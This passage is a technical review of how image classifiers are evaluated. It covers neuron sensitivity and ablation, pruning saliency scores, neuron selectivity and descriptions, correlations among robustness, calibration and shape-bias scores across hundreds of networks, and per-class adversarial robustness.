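To link this measure to robustness, Zhang and colleagues used PGD to make a VGG-16 network assign CIFAR-10 images to a chosen wrong class. In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to that class is its activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class's output. The rank correlation between contribution and sensitivity averaged 0.428 over the ten classes, so the neurons that changed most also tended to push the network towards the wrong answer. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because both measures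 include the activation on the attacked image.

They then scaled down the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons and, separately, those of the same number of less sensitive neurons. When they multiplied the outputs by 0.95, scaling down the sensitive neurons left the network more resistant to attacks than scaling down the others, with about the same accuracy on clean images. At about 0.7, the network could no longer classify clean images if the sensitive neurons were scaled down, but it still could if the others were. The network needs its sensitive neurons for clean images too, so an engineer can't make it robust just by removing them.

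Training experiments give better evidence. Adversarial training lowered sensitivity throughout the network and raised accuracy under PGD from 0.1% to 37.4%. When Zhang and colleagues also penalised changes in the most sensitive neurons, accuracy rose to 39.6%. Penalising all neurons instead gave 37.9%, and a random 10% gave 35.5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the measure identifies neurons that matter for robustness.

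Sensitivity scores are hard to compare between networks. Doubling a neuron's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged but doubles the neuron's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide the change in activation by the size of the clean activation. At the strongest attack setting, this ratio averaged 1.88 in the last convolutional layer of the ordinary network and 0.66 in the adversarially trained one. After ReLU set negative values to zero, the ratio in the ordinary network rose to 15.83. They conclude that ReLU amplifies the attack, but the zeros also reduce the size of the clean activation, which would raise the ratio anyway. Guo and colleagues use the undivided version in their set of robustness measures.

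### Ablation

Ablation tests a neuron's effect directly. Testers usually switch the neuron off by holding its activation at zero, but they can also hold it at another value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

Morcos and colleagues also switched off more and more neurons in random order and plotted the network's accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, the area under this curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. When the researchers used the area to choose among 48 settings, the chosen network was on average only one percentage point less accurate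 than the best. An engineer with little labelled data might therefore use ablation to choose a network without setting any data aside, although the researchers say the method still needs testing on harder data sets.

Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a share of the neurons at each step, can make this ablation test misleading. A network that memorises its training data can learn just enough redundant copies of that information to keep working without that share. In the experiments, networks trained on random labels with dropout lost little accuracy until the ablated share exceeded the share dropped in training, after which accuracy fell quickly.

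A tester can also ablate neurons by location. *D-Score* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) divides every convolutional layer into the same grid and switches off the neurons in one square at a time across all layers. The drops in accuracy show which parts of the picture contain the evidence the network relies on. The method then shrinks each test image, moves it towards each square in turn, and measures accuracy again. This would expose a classifier that depends on where objects appear, as the star-and-moon network does.

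### Estimating an ablation

Exact ablation is slow. Ablating each of VGG-16's 4,224 convolutional channels separately would mean running the whole data set 4,224 times. Engineers who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, have developed quicker estimates that also work as tests.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, introduced an estimate for single weights in 1990. If *δ*ᵢ is the change in weight *i*, the network's error changes by approximately

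Σᵢ *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ + ½ Σᵢ *h*ᵢᵢ*δ*ᵢ² + ½ Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *h*ᵢⱼ*δ*ᵢ*δ*ⱼ

Each *g*ᵢ is a gradient, and the second derivatives *h* measure how quickly the gradients change. Le Cun and colleagues drop the first term because the gradients should be zero once training has finished. They drop the last term, which covers interactions between weights, because even their network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting a weight *w* changes it by −*w*, which leaves

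saliency = ½*hw*²

A weight of 2 with *h* = 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with *h* = 1 has a saliency of 0.125. Deleting the smallest weights first would therefore remove the more important of the two. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which presents a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, also warns that small weights can be necessary for low error.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, keep the first term instead and score whole channels. Removing a neuron changes its activation from *a* to 0, so the loss *L* changes by about −*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*. Their score, called the first-order Taylor score, is the absolute value of this change. A later version, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), estimates the squared change:

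Taylor score = (*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*)²

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Absolute score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If neuron A is four times as active as neuron B, but the loss is ten times as sensitive to B's activation, B matters more. Absolute and squared scores always rank neurons in the same order on a single image, but may rank them differently when averaged over several. For example, a neuron with absolute scores of 0.3 and 0.3 on two images has a higher average than one with scores of 0.5 and 0 (0.3 against 0.25), but a lower average if the scores are squared first (0.09 against 0.125).

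Le Cun and colleagues and Molchanov and colleagues disagree about whether the first term is useful. Molchanov and colleagues accept that gradients average about zero after training, but point out that they are not zero on individual images. If *a* × ∂*L*/∂*a* is 0.5 on one image and −0.5 on another, the average is zero but the average absolute value is 0.5. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) found that the gradients of trained convolutional networks are rarely zero, and that adding the first term to a second-order score significantly improved results. The Taylor score is also faster to compute; in Molchanov and colleagues' software, Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long.

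Both estimates can miss an important neuron or weight. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the second-order method assumes a small change to the network, and that deleting a large weight breaks this assumption. The Taylor score fails when the network is very confident, because the loss gradient is then close to zero and even an essential neuron scores almost nothing. The same near-zero gradient stops FGSM and PGD from working. Both estimates also miss redundancy, as does exact ablation of one neuron at a time. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one does no harm, but removing both may ruin the answer.

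### What tolerance to pruning shows

Some test suites, including AI-Compass, prune a network step by step and track its accuracy against the pruning rate, which is the share of parameters removed so far. If accuracy hasn't dropped at a pruning rate of 50%, the removed half of the parameters wasn't necessary for classifying those test images.

The same network can look highly redundant or fragile, depending on the rule for choosing which weights to delete. In Le Cun and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, deleting the least salient weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

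Retraining also changes what the test measures. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 60% of its parameters with almost no change in error. This shows that a smaller network can learn the task, but the original network may still have used the deleted parameters. A test of the original network should therefore leave out retraining.

The apparent effect of pruning also depends on how performance is measured. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a larger digit-recognition network, its mean squared error on new digits rose by 50%, but the share of digits it misclassified fell.

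It is unclear whether high redundancy is good or bad. A network with backups may keep working if part of it fails, and Morcos and colleagues found that networks that tolerated ablation also did better on new images. But Le Cun and colleagues saw surplus weights as a problem, because networks with too many weights for their training data generalise poorly. The dropout experiment shows that a network can also have backups for what it has memorised. A suite that rewards or penalises tolerance to pruning therefore needs a stated reason for doing so. An engineer fitting a network onto a phone may welcome redundancy because it leaves room for compression, while someone paying to run the full network may see it as waste.

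### Selectivity and importance

Researchers often call a neuron a "dog detector" when it responds strongly to dogs and weakly to other things. The label describes only the neuron's selectivity. The network's answers may hardly depend on the neuron, and people may not recognise a dog in the images that activate it most.

Morcos and colleagues measure selectivity by comparing a neuron's average activation for its favourite class, *μ*_max, with its average for all the other classes, *μ*_rest:

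selectivity = (*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest)

A neuron whose activation averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity score of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. Morcos and colleagues compared this score with the damage from ablating each neuron. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, where the more selective neurons were, if anything, less important. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be a misleading way to understand a network.

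Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy does not show what selective neurons do. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, they ablated a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, ablating the channel lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

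Selectivity predicted the largest accuracy drop in any single class better than it predicted the drop in overall accuracy, but how much better is less certain. Zhou and colleagues describe a strong correlation, while *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports one with a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Testers should therefore report the effect of an ablation on each class and not use selectivity as a substitute for ablation.

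Other ablation studies conflict. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes one in which selectivity looked unhelpful when the researchers removed single neurons but mildly helpful when they removed several. In a study of language networks, removing neurons that were selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle the matter. It removes a neuron from a network that has learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They changed the training instead:

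training loss = cross-entropy loss − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Reducing selectivity raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut the average selectivity of a similar network by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network less accurate. These networks didn't need highly selective neurons to classify images, but a network trained normally may still rely on the ones it has, as the bed channel shows.

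### InterpScore

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, combines selectivity, causal effect, robustness and human recognition in a score for single neurons. He tested ten channels of CLIP, a model that links images with text. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of 640 numbers that represents its content. Each channel gets four scores for the concept it is supposed to detect:

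- Selectivity is how well the channel's activation separates images of the concept from other images, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.
- Causal effect is 1 − e^(−*c*), where *c* is the average relative change in the embedding when the tester switches the channel off or doubles its activation.
- Robustness compares the channel's average activation on clean images with its average on noisy, shuffled or attacked versions that people still recognise. If the activation falls from 2.82 to 1.08, the score is 1.08/2.82, or 0.38.
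- Human recognition is the share of strongly activating images in which people see the concept. These include synthetic images, which a program designs to activate the channel as much as possible.

InterpScore is the average of the four. These are the results for five of the ten channels:

| Channel | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Human recognition | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
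| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 | 0.507 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

All five are almost perfectly selective, but they differ widely on every other measure. People easily recognise mushrooms in the images that activate the mushroom channel, but the channel has the smallest causal effect of the ten. The fashion-model channel has the largest effect, although people recognise its concept less than half the time.

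The channel for Donald Trump shows how selectivity can mislead. It separated photographs of Trump from other photographs almost perfectly, and people recognised him in about 65% of the noisy, shuffled and attacked versions. The synthetic images activated the channel even more strongly than the photographs, but nobody recognised Trump in any of them.

The average is less useful than the separate scores. Selectivity is about 1 for every channel, so it adds about 0.25 to each average and has no effect on the ranking. Human recognition varies most, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, compared with 0.14 for robustness and 0.07 for causal effect. The ranking therefore mainly reflects human recognition, even though all four scores have equal weight.

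Bocini also argues that the other three scores together predict human recognition better than selectivity does. He reports a rank correlation of 0.33, but with ten channels this is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.347), and the scores in his table give a correlation of only 0.09. He reports a strong trade-off between causal effect and robustness, with a correlation of −0.76, but the table gives 0.02. The caption gives the Arabic channel's causal effect as zero, while the table lists it as 0.207, the fourth highest of the ten. The thesis shows that a channel can score high on one of the four properties and low on another, but it isn't good evidence that any of them predicts another.

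### Neurons with several meanings

All these tests can mislead when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and one neuron's average activation is 10 for cats, 10 for cars and 0 for each of the other classes. Its average over the nine classes other than cats is 10/9, so its selectivity is 0.8, the same as that of the dog neuron in the earlier example, which strongly preferred one class.

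Information may also be spread over several neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and another to cats and boats.

| Image | Cat-and-car neuron | Cat-and-boat neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | on | on |
| Car | on | off |
| Boat | off | on |

Neither neuron identifies a cat on its own, but together they distinguish all three classes. If a tester switches off the cat-and-car neuron, cats produce the same pattern as boats. The ablation shows that the network needs this neuron to recognise cats, but it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron detects cats.

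Trained networks do seem to spread information in this way. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common training step that rescales activations, made channels less selective but increased the total information they carried about the classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have almost no selective channels, and these networks still classified most images correctly, so their information about the classes must have been in combinations of channels. Combinations of neurons, such as the learned features that researchers extract from language models, may therefore be a better unit of study than single neurons.

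### Testing a neuron's description

Programs can now write descriptions of neurons. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024) describes one, CLIP-Dissect, which needs no images labelled with concepts and runs 10 to 200 times faster than earlier methods. Someone still has to check that the descriptions are right, and a high selectivity score is not enough to show this.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, including 40 of dogs and 60 of other animals. A neuron responds equally to all 100 animals and to nothing else, and a program describes it as a dog detector. The AUC, here the chance that a dog image ranks above a non-dog image (ties count as half), is

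(900 + ½ × 60) / 960 = 0.97

Every dog image activates the neuron, but only 40 of the 100 images that activate it show dogs. The description still gets a nearly perfect score, and the score would have been 1 if the tester had compared dogs only with furniture. The tester therefore needs to check both whether images that fit the description activate the neuron and whether images that activate the neuron fit the description.

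Bocini's selectivity score is closely related to AUC, so it has the same weakness. His causal test has a similar gap because it measures an ablation's effect only on images of the named concept. If a channel named for puppies also responded to cars, the test would not measure the effect on images of cars.

Testers can check the scoring method by giving it a description they know to be wrong. In the animal example, changing the correct description, "animal", to "dog" lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.97, so AUC is a poor way to catch this mistake. The share of activating images that fit the description falls much further, from 100% to 40%. Bocini cites a 2025 framework by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng that includes sanity checks for evaluating neuron explanations, but his thesis does not report testing any of the ten channels against a deliberately wrong description.

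## How scores on different axes relate across many models

If networks that did well on one test usually did well on all the others, one test would be enough. Checking this requires running the same tests on many networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, one of the largest such studies, Hesse and colleagues scored 326 published image classifiers on nine properties.

### Nine scores for each network

All the networks sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The means and standard deviations below leave out the top and bottom 10% of networks on each property.

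| Property | How the study scores it | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of clean images classified correctly | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Corruption robustness | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, divided by clean accuracy | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Domain robustness | Accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images, divided by clean accuracy | 0.57 | 0.15 |
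| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 0.0045 | 0.0027 |
| Class balance | 1 minus the spread of accuracy and confidence across classes | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Object focus | 1 minus the accuracy lost when the background comes from another class | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Shape bias | Share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Size | Millions of parameters (lower is better) | 55 | 43 |

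When a property has several measures, the study usually takes their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. If a network keeps 64% of its accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD, its adversarial robustness score is √(0.64 × 0.01) = 0.08. This is well below the ordinary average of 0.33 but eight times the PGD score of 0.01.

One of the two calibration measures sorts predictions into 15 groups by confidence:

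expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose half of a network's predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 but only 80% of them are right, and the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The other measure makes the same comparison separately for each class.

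Hesse and colleagues measure object focus by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. If accuracy is 85% with backgrounds from the same class and 78% with backgrounds from random classes, object focus is 1 − (0.85 − 0.78) = 0.93. They measure shape bias with images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A higher shape bias is closer to human vision, but they accept that some applications may need texture more.

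The study leaves out explainability scores because they depend on the explanation method, a problem that Elangovan and Ting describe. It also has no neuron-level tests, so its correlations can't show whether a test suite needs them.

### Most scores rise together

These are the rank correlations across all 326 networks. An asterisk marks those that are not statistically significant.

| | Accuracy | Adversarial | Corruption | Domain | Calibration error | Class balance | Object focus | Shape bias |
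|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.44 | | | | | | | |
| Corruption | 0.62 | 0.01* | | | | | | |
| Domain | 0.35 | −0.08* | 0.80 | | | | | |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | 0.07* | 0.08* | 0.25 | | | | |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.08* | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 | | | |
| Object focus | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.09* | 0.57 | | |
| Shape bias | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.52 | |
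| Parameters | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11* | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Among the axes other than calibration and size, 18 of the 21 correlations are positive and significant, and none is significantly negative. This is the best evidence against a suite with many axes. Corruption robustness and domain robustness have a correlation of 0.80. If the scores were normally distributed, the two tests would rank about 80% of randomly chosen pairs of networks in the same order. An engineer with little computing time might reasonably run only one of them. Under the same assumption, the correlation of 0.44 between accuracy and adversarial robustness would mean agreement on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

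Some changes to training also improve most scores. One is to pretrain a network on unlabelled images and then fine-tune all of it on ImageNet. Across 25 comparisons with ordinary networks, this raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, corruption robustness from 0.67 to 0.73 and domain robustness from 0.58 to 0.73. Only calibration and size became slightly worse.

The correlations could partly reflect differences in design, since newer and larger networks tend to score better on many tests. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) removed this influence by comparing 48 networks that all use the ResNet-50 design and differ only in training. Many of the test scores still had clear positive correlations. The exceptions were accuracy under PGD, an adversarial attack, and accuracy on images with altered textures. Some tests are therefore partly redundant even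 when the design is fixed, but adversarial robustness still needs to be tested separately.

The correlation between shape bias and accuracy also changed sign when only networks of the same design were compared. It was weakly positive across the 326 networks, but across the 48 ResNet-50s, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary test images. Larger networks tend to have both higher accuracy and more shape bias, which may explain the positive correlation. A developer therefore can't use a correlation across different designs to predict what will happen if they increase the shape bias of one network.

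Domain robustness and corruption robustness are closely correlated across models (0.80), but vision-language models, which match images with text, outperform standard networks on only one of the two. They scored 1.00 on domain robustness, compared with 0.56 for standard networks, and 0.60 on corruption robustness, compared with 0.62. Dropping the domain test because of the correlation would therefore have hidden their main strength.

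### Two ways to raise adversarial robustness

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of matched networks. One comparison was between 11 networks with adversarial training and 11 similar ones without it. Another covered 19 designs and compared ordinary training with a long recipe from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). The recipe combines newer optimisers with ways of altering the training images, and its longest version runs for 600 passes through the data. Wightman and colleagues developed it to make an old design competitive again, and it brought a plain ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy.

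| Score | Ordinary → adversarial training | Ordinary → long recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness (FGSM and PGD) | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.47 |
| Score under AutoAttack | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.50 → 0.06 |
| Domain robustness | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 → 0.0068 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |
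| Class balance | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Object focus | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.92 |
| Shape bias | 0.29 → 0.72 | 0.25 → 0.27 |

Someone who looked only at accuracy would reject adversarial training and see almost no difference between the long recipe and ordinary training. If they also tested the models with FGSM and PGD, the recipe would seem to provide most of the robustness without reducing accuracy.

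Most of this apparent robustness disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger set of four attacks. The recipe's gain shrinks from 0.35 to 0.02, while the gain from adversarial training remains large. Gradient masking may explain the larger gain under FGSM and PGD. These attacks follow the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but the recipe trains the network with a multi-label objective, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This mismatch may have made the attacks less effective. Hesse and colleagues instead suggest that the recipe moves the boundaries between classes further from the images, but this is less likely because it should also have made AutoAttack less effective.

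AutoAttack and PGD probably didn't allow the same amount of change to the image. Adversarially trained networks scored 0.68 under AutoAttack and 0.52 under PGD, but AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so its score should not be higher if the limit is the same. The limit for FGSM and PGD was 8/255, but the study's formula for PGD has no projection step, so ten steps could move a pixel by up to 80/255 if the code followed the formula exactly. If AutoAttack did have the tighter limit, the recipe's result is even worse, because smaller changes were enough to break its networks.

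Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD as their main test because nearly all ordinary networks score below 0.1 under AutoAttack. The average AutoAttack score across all the networks is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the scores are too close together to rank the networks well. Hesse and colleagues also report that their significant correlations hold under either test. But FGSM and PGD are useful for separating ordinary networks only if the differences they find are real, and results for the recipe show that some are not. Fine-tuning after pretraining on unlabelled images also raised adversarial robustness from 0.16 to 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, but left it at 0.07 under AutoAttack.

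One AutoAttack result is probably a copying error. The study lists 0.11 for convolutional networks and 0.20 for transformers, the same figures as under FGSM and PGD, although the average for all networks is only 0.04.

### The collapse under corruption

The drop in corruption robustness from 0.50 to 0.06 with the recipe is harder to judge. It would mean that networks with 80% accuracy on clean images correctly classify only about 5% of corrupted ones. Some individual networks that did not use the recipe show similar drops, while closely related networks score normally.

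| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RegNet-y-3.2gf | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RegNet-y-4gf | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| RegNet-y-8gf | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The three RegNets have the same design in different sizes, and the two CLIP models learned from the same collection of images and text. Some of these drops could come from differences in training, or from a mistake in how the program prepared the corrupted images for certain networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that some published test results came from inconsistent image preparation, and that even differences in JPEG decoding can cause significant errors, so they ran every test on one system with identical preparation. The corruption result needs a similar check before anyone attributes it to long training.

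The doubt also affects the correlation of 0.01 between adversarial and corruption robustness. The recipe's three versions, with 19 designs each, account for 57 of the 326 networks. All 57 are convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection. As a group, they have high scores under FGSM and PGD but very low corruption scores, which pulls the correlation down. The correlation was negative among convolutional networks trained on that collection, but not among those trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and it was positive among transformers. Hesse and colleagues got a correlation of 0.65 when they repeated an earlier study by Liu and colleagues with a similar selection of models.

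A figure for "all models" therefore depends on which models the researchers collected. The significance tests don't account for this, because they treat the 326 networks as independent although many are versions of the same design.

### Calibration is mostly separate

Calibration error correlates only weakly with most other scores. The largest correlation is 0.49, with class balance, and networks with better class balance tended to have worse calibration.

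A developer can change calibration without changing what the network predicts, which may be one reason for the weak correlations. Dividing all the outputs by a constant *T* changes the confidence but not the labels. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show that it doesn't change provable robustness either. If *L* limits how fast the outputs can change as the image changes, no attack within this distance of a correctly classified image can alter the label:

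guaranteed distance = (correct output − largest other output) / (√2 × *L*)

With a gap of 4 between the outputs and *L* = 2, the distance is 1.41. Dividing the outputs by 2 reduces the gap to 2 and *L* to 1, so the distance is still 1.41. Changing *L* during training, however, changes the features the network learns, its accuracy and its robustness.

Small comparisons can also mislead about calibration. In three pairs of networks, adversarial training reduced expected calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. In the 11 pairs that Hesse and colleagues compared, it slightly increased the combined calibration error, but the evidence for that increase is weak because the study marks differences as notable up to a *p*-value of 0.2.

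### Networks built to be interpretable

B-cos networks replace the usual weighted sums with an operation that encourages a neuron's weights to line up with its input. The weights should then resemble the pattern the neuron responded to, which makes the network easier to explain. Hesse and colleagues compared 12 B-cos networks with standard versions.

| Score | Standard | B-cos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.75 |
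| Adversarial robustness | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Domain robustness | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Calibration error | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Shape bias | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Hesse and colleagues suggest that forcing weights and inputs to align limits what the network can represent. With B-cos, corruption robustness fell from 0.51 to 0.14 in ResNet-50 but stayed at 0.66 in the transformer ViT-B/16, so the average doesn't show that interpretable designs must be fragile. The comparison also has no interpretability score, so it doesn't measure what users gain from B-cos.

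When Hesse and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of networks pretrained on unlabelled images, the networks relied more on the background than ordinary networks did, with an object focus of 0.88 compared with 0.93. Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network combines most strongly, would suggest the opposite. Earlier researchers had found that these maps closely follow the outlines of objects in transformers pretrained on unlabelled images.

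### Do robust networks have clearer explanations?

Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look clearer to people. These maps tend to follow edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks often look like noise.

A model that just adds up weighted pixels shows why this might happen. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to *ε*, the largest possible drop in the output is

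*ε* × Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ|

Suppose a pixel is on average *μ* brighter in images of the class than in other images. Giving it a positive weight *w* raises the output for the class by *wμ* on average, but lets the attacker remove *wε*. The pixel helps only if *μ* is larger than *ε*. With *ε* = 0.03, adversarial training would keep a pixel that is 0.2 brighter and drop one that is 0.01 brighter. The gradient map of this model is its list of weights, so thousands of weak pixels disappear from it.

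Adversarial training makes the saliency map clearer because it changes the model. The earlier, noisy map was also correct, since the model did use the many weak pixels it showed. A clear map from a robust network is therefore not evidence that the explanation method has become more accurate.

The comparison by Hesse and colleagues suggests that the maps are also clearer because adversarially trained networks rely more on an object's outline, as people expect them to. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72. It did not raise object focus, so the networks relied on the background about as much as before.

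Later measurements don't show a general advantage for robust networks. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, robust and non-robust networks each did better on one of two scores, insertion and deletion. Both scores also depend partly on the network's confidence, so they don't establish which networks are easier to explain.

### Explanations of noisy malaria images

Robustness and interpretability can also be linked within one network, if small changes to the image alter the explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Efficiency, Robustness and Explainability in Deep Learning for Malaria Diagnosis*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained four networks to tell infected blood cells from healthy ones. The networks' average accuracies ranged from 95.8% to 96.4%, and the differences were not statistically significant, although the largest network had about 21 times as many parameters as the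 smallest.

For each network, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and added noise or blur. They then measured the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps of each altered image and its original. The correlation stayed above 0.9 under mild noise. In every convolutional network except ResNet-18, it began to fall under moderate Gaussian noise, at levels they consider plausible in a clinic with poor equipment. They warn that a clinician might then see a correct diagnosis next to a misleading map.

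| Network | Accuracy, moderate noise | Accuracy, heaviest noise | Confidence, heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 73% | 0.854 |
| MobileNetV3 | 95% | 70% | 0.737 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98% | 51% | 0.687 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92% | 57% | 0.826 |

Under moderate noise, the maps changed but accuracy held up fairly well, so the predictions usually stayed the same. But the maps changed most under heavy noise, when accuracy had also collapsed. Half of the images showed infected cells, so EfficientNet-B0's 51% accuracy is no better than guessing. Kanamugire and Djoumessi say the maps' stability closely follows the network's confidence. The study therefore gives only limited support to the claim that explanations fail while predictions remain sound. A changed map may also be correct, if the noise made the network use different evidence.

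The researchers also suggest calling in a human when confidence is low, because they found that confidence falls before accuracy does. This was true for mild speckled noise, but under the heaviest Gaussian noise, accuracy fell further than confidence in all four networks. ViT-B/16 was right 57% of the time with an average confidence of 0.826. The study defines confidence as the probability given to the correct class, but 0.826 is too high to fit that definition. With two classes, a network that answers wrongly gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the average could not exceed 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.785. The figure is more likely to be the network's confidence in its own answer, which would mean the network was badly overconfident when a human check was most needed.

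### Uneven robustness across classes

A robustness score averages over classes, so it can hide a class that is easy to attack. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 22 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. They score each image by how far the correct class leads:

image score = 1.25 × max(0, probability of the correct class − largest other probability)

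The score for a class is the average over its images. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four, even though the networks were trained with different methods. Shah and colleagues conclude that the data is probably the cause, since cats and dogs look alike.

They also found that networks with a higher average score tend to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which they describe as a tension between robustness and fairness. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks show why this finding needs careful interpretation. Relative inequality here is the average difference between two classes' scores, divided by twice the average class score.

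| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average score | Gap | Worst class | Relative inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.218 | 0.142 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.047 | 0.194 |

Wu2020 has a smaller gap than Augustin2020, but its worst class scores much lower and its classes are less equal in relative terms. The same pattern holds across the 17 networks. In the published scores, networks with higher average scores tend to have wider gaps (rank correlation 0.90), higher worst-class scores (0.93) and less relative inequality (−0.81). More robust networks have wider gaps mainly because all their class scores are higher, and the strongest classes gain most.

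The two networks are also about equally accurate under AutoAttack, so robustness to that attack cannot explain most of the large difference in their average scores. The score also rises with confidence. Multiplying the outputs of one ImageNet network by ten raised its average score from 0.545 to 0.800 without making it any harder to fool. A more confident network will tend to have both a higher average and a wider gap. If AutoAttack accuracy replaces the average score, the correlation with the gap falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

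Testers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy under attack for each class. According to Shah and colleagues, Benz and colleagues did this in earlier work and found differences of more than 30 percentage points between classes in the same network.

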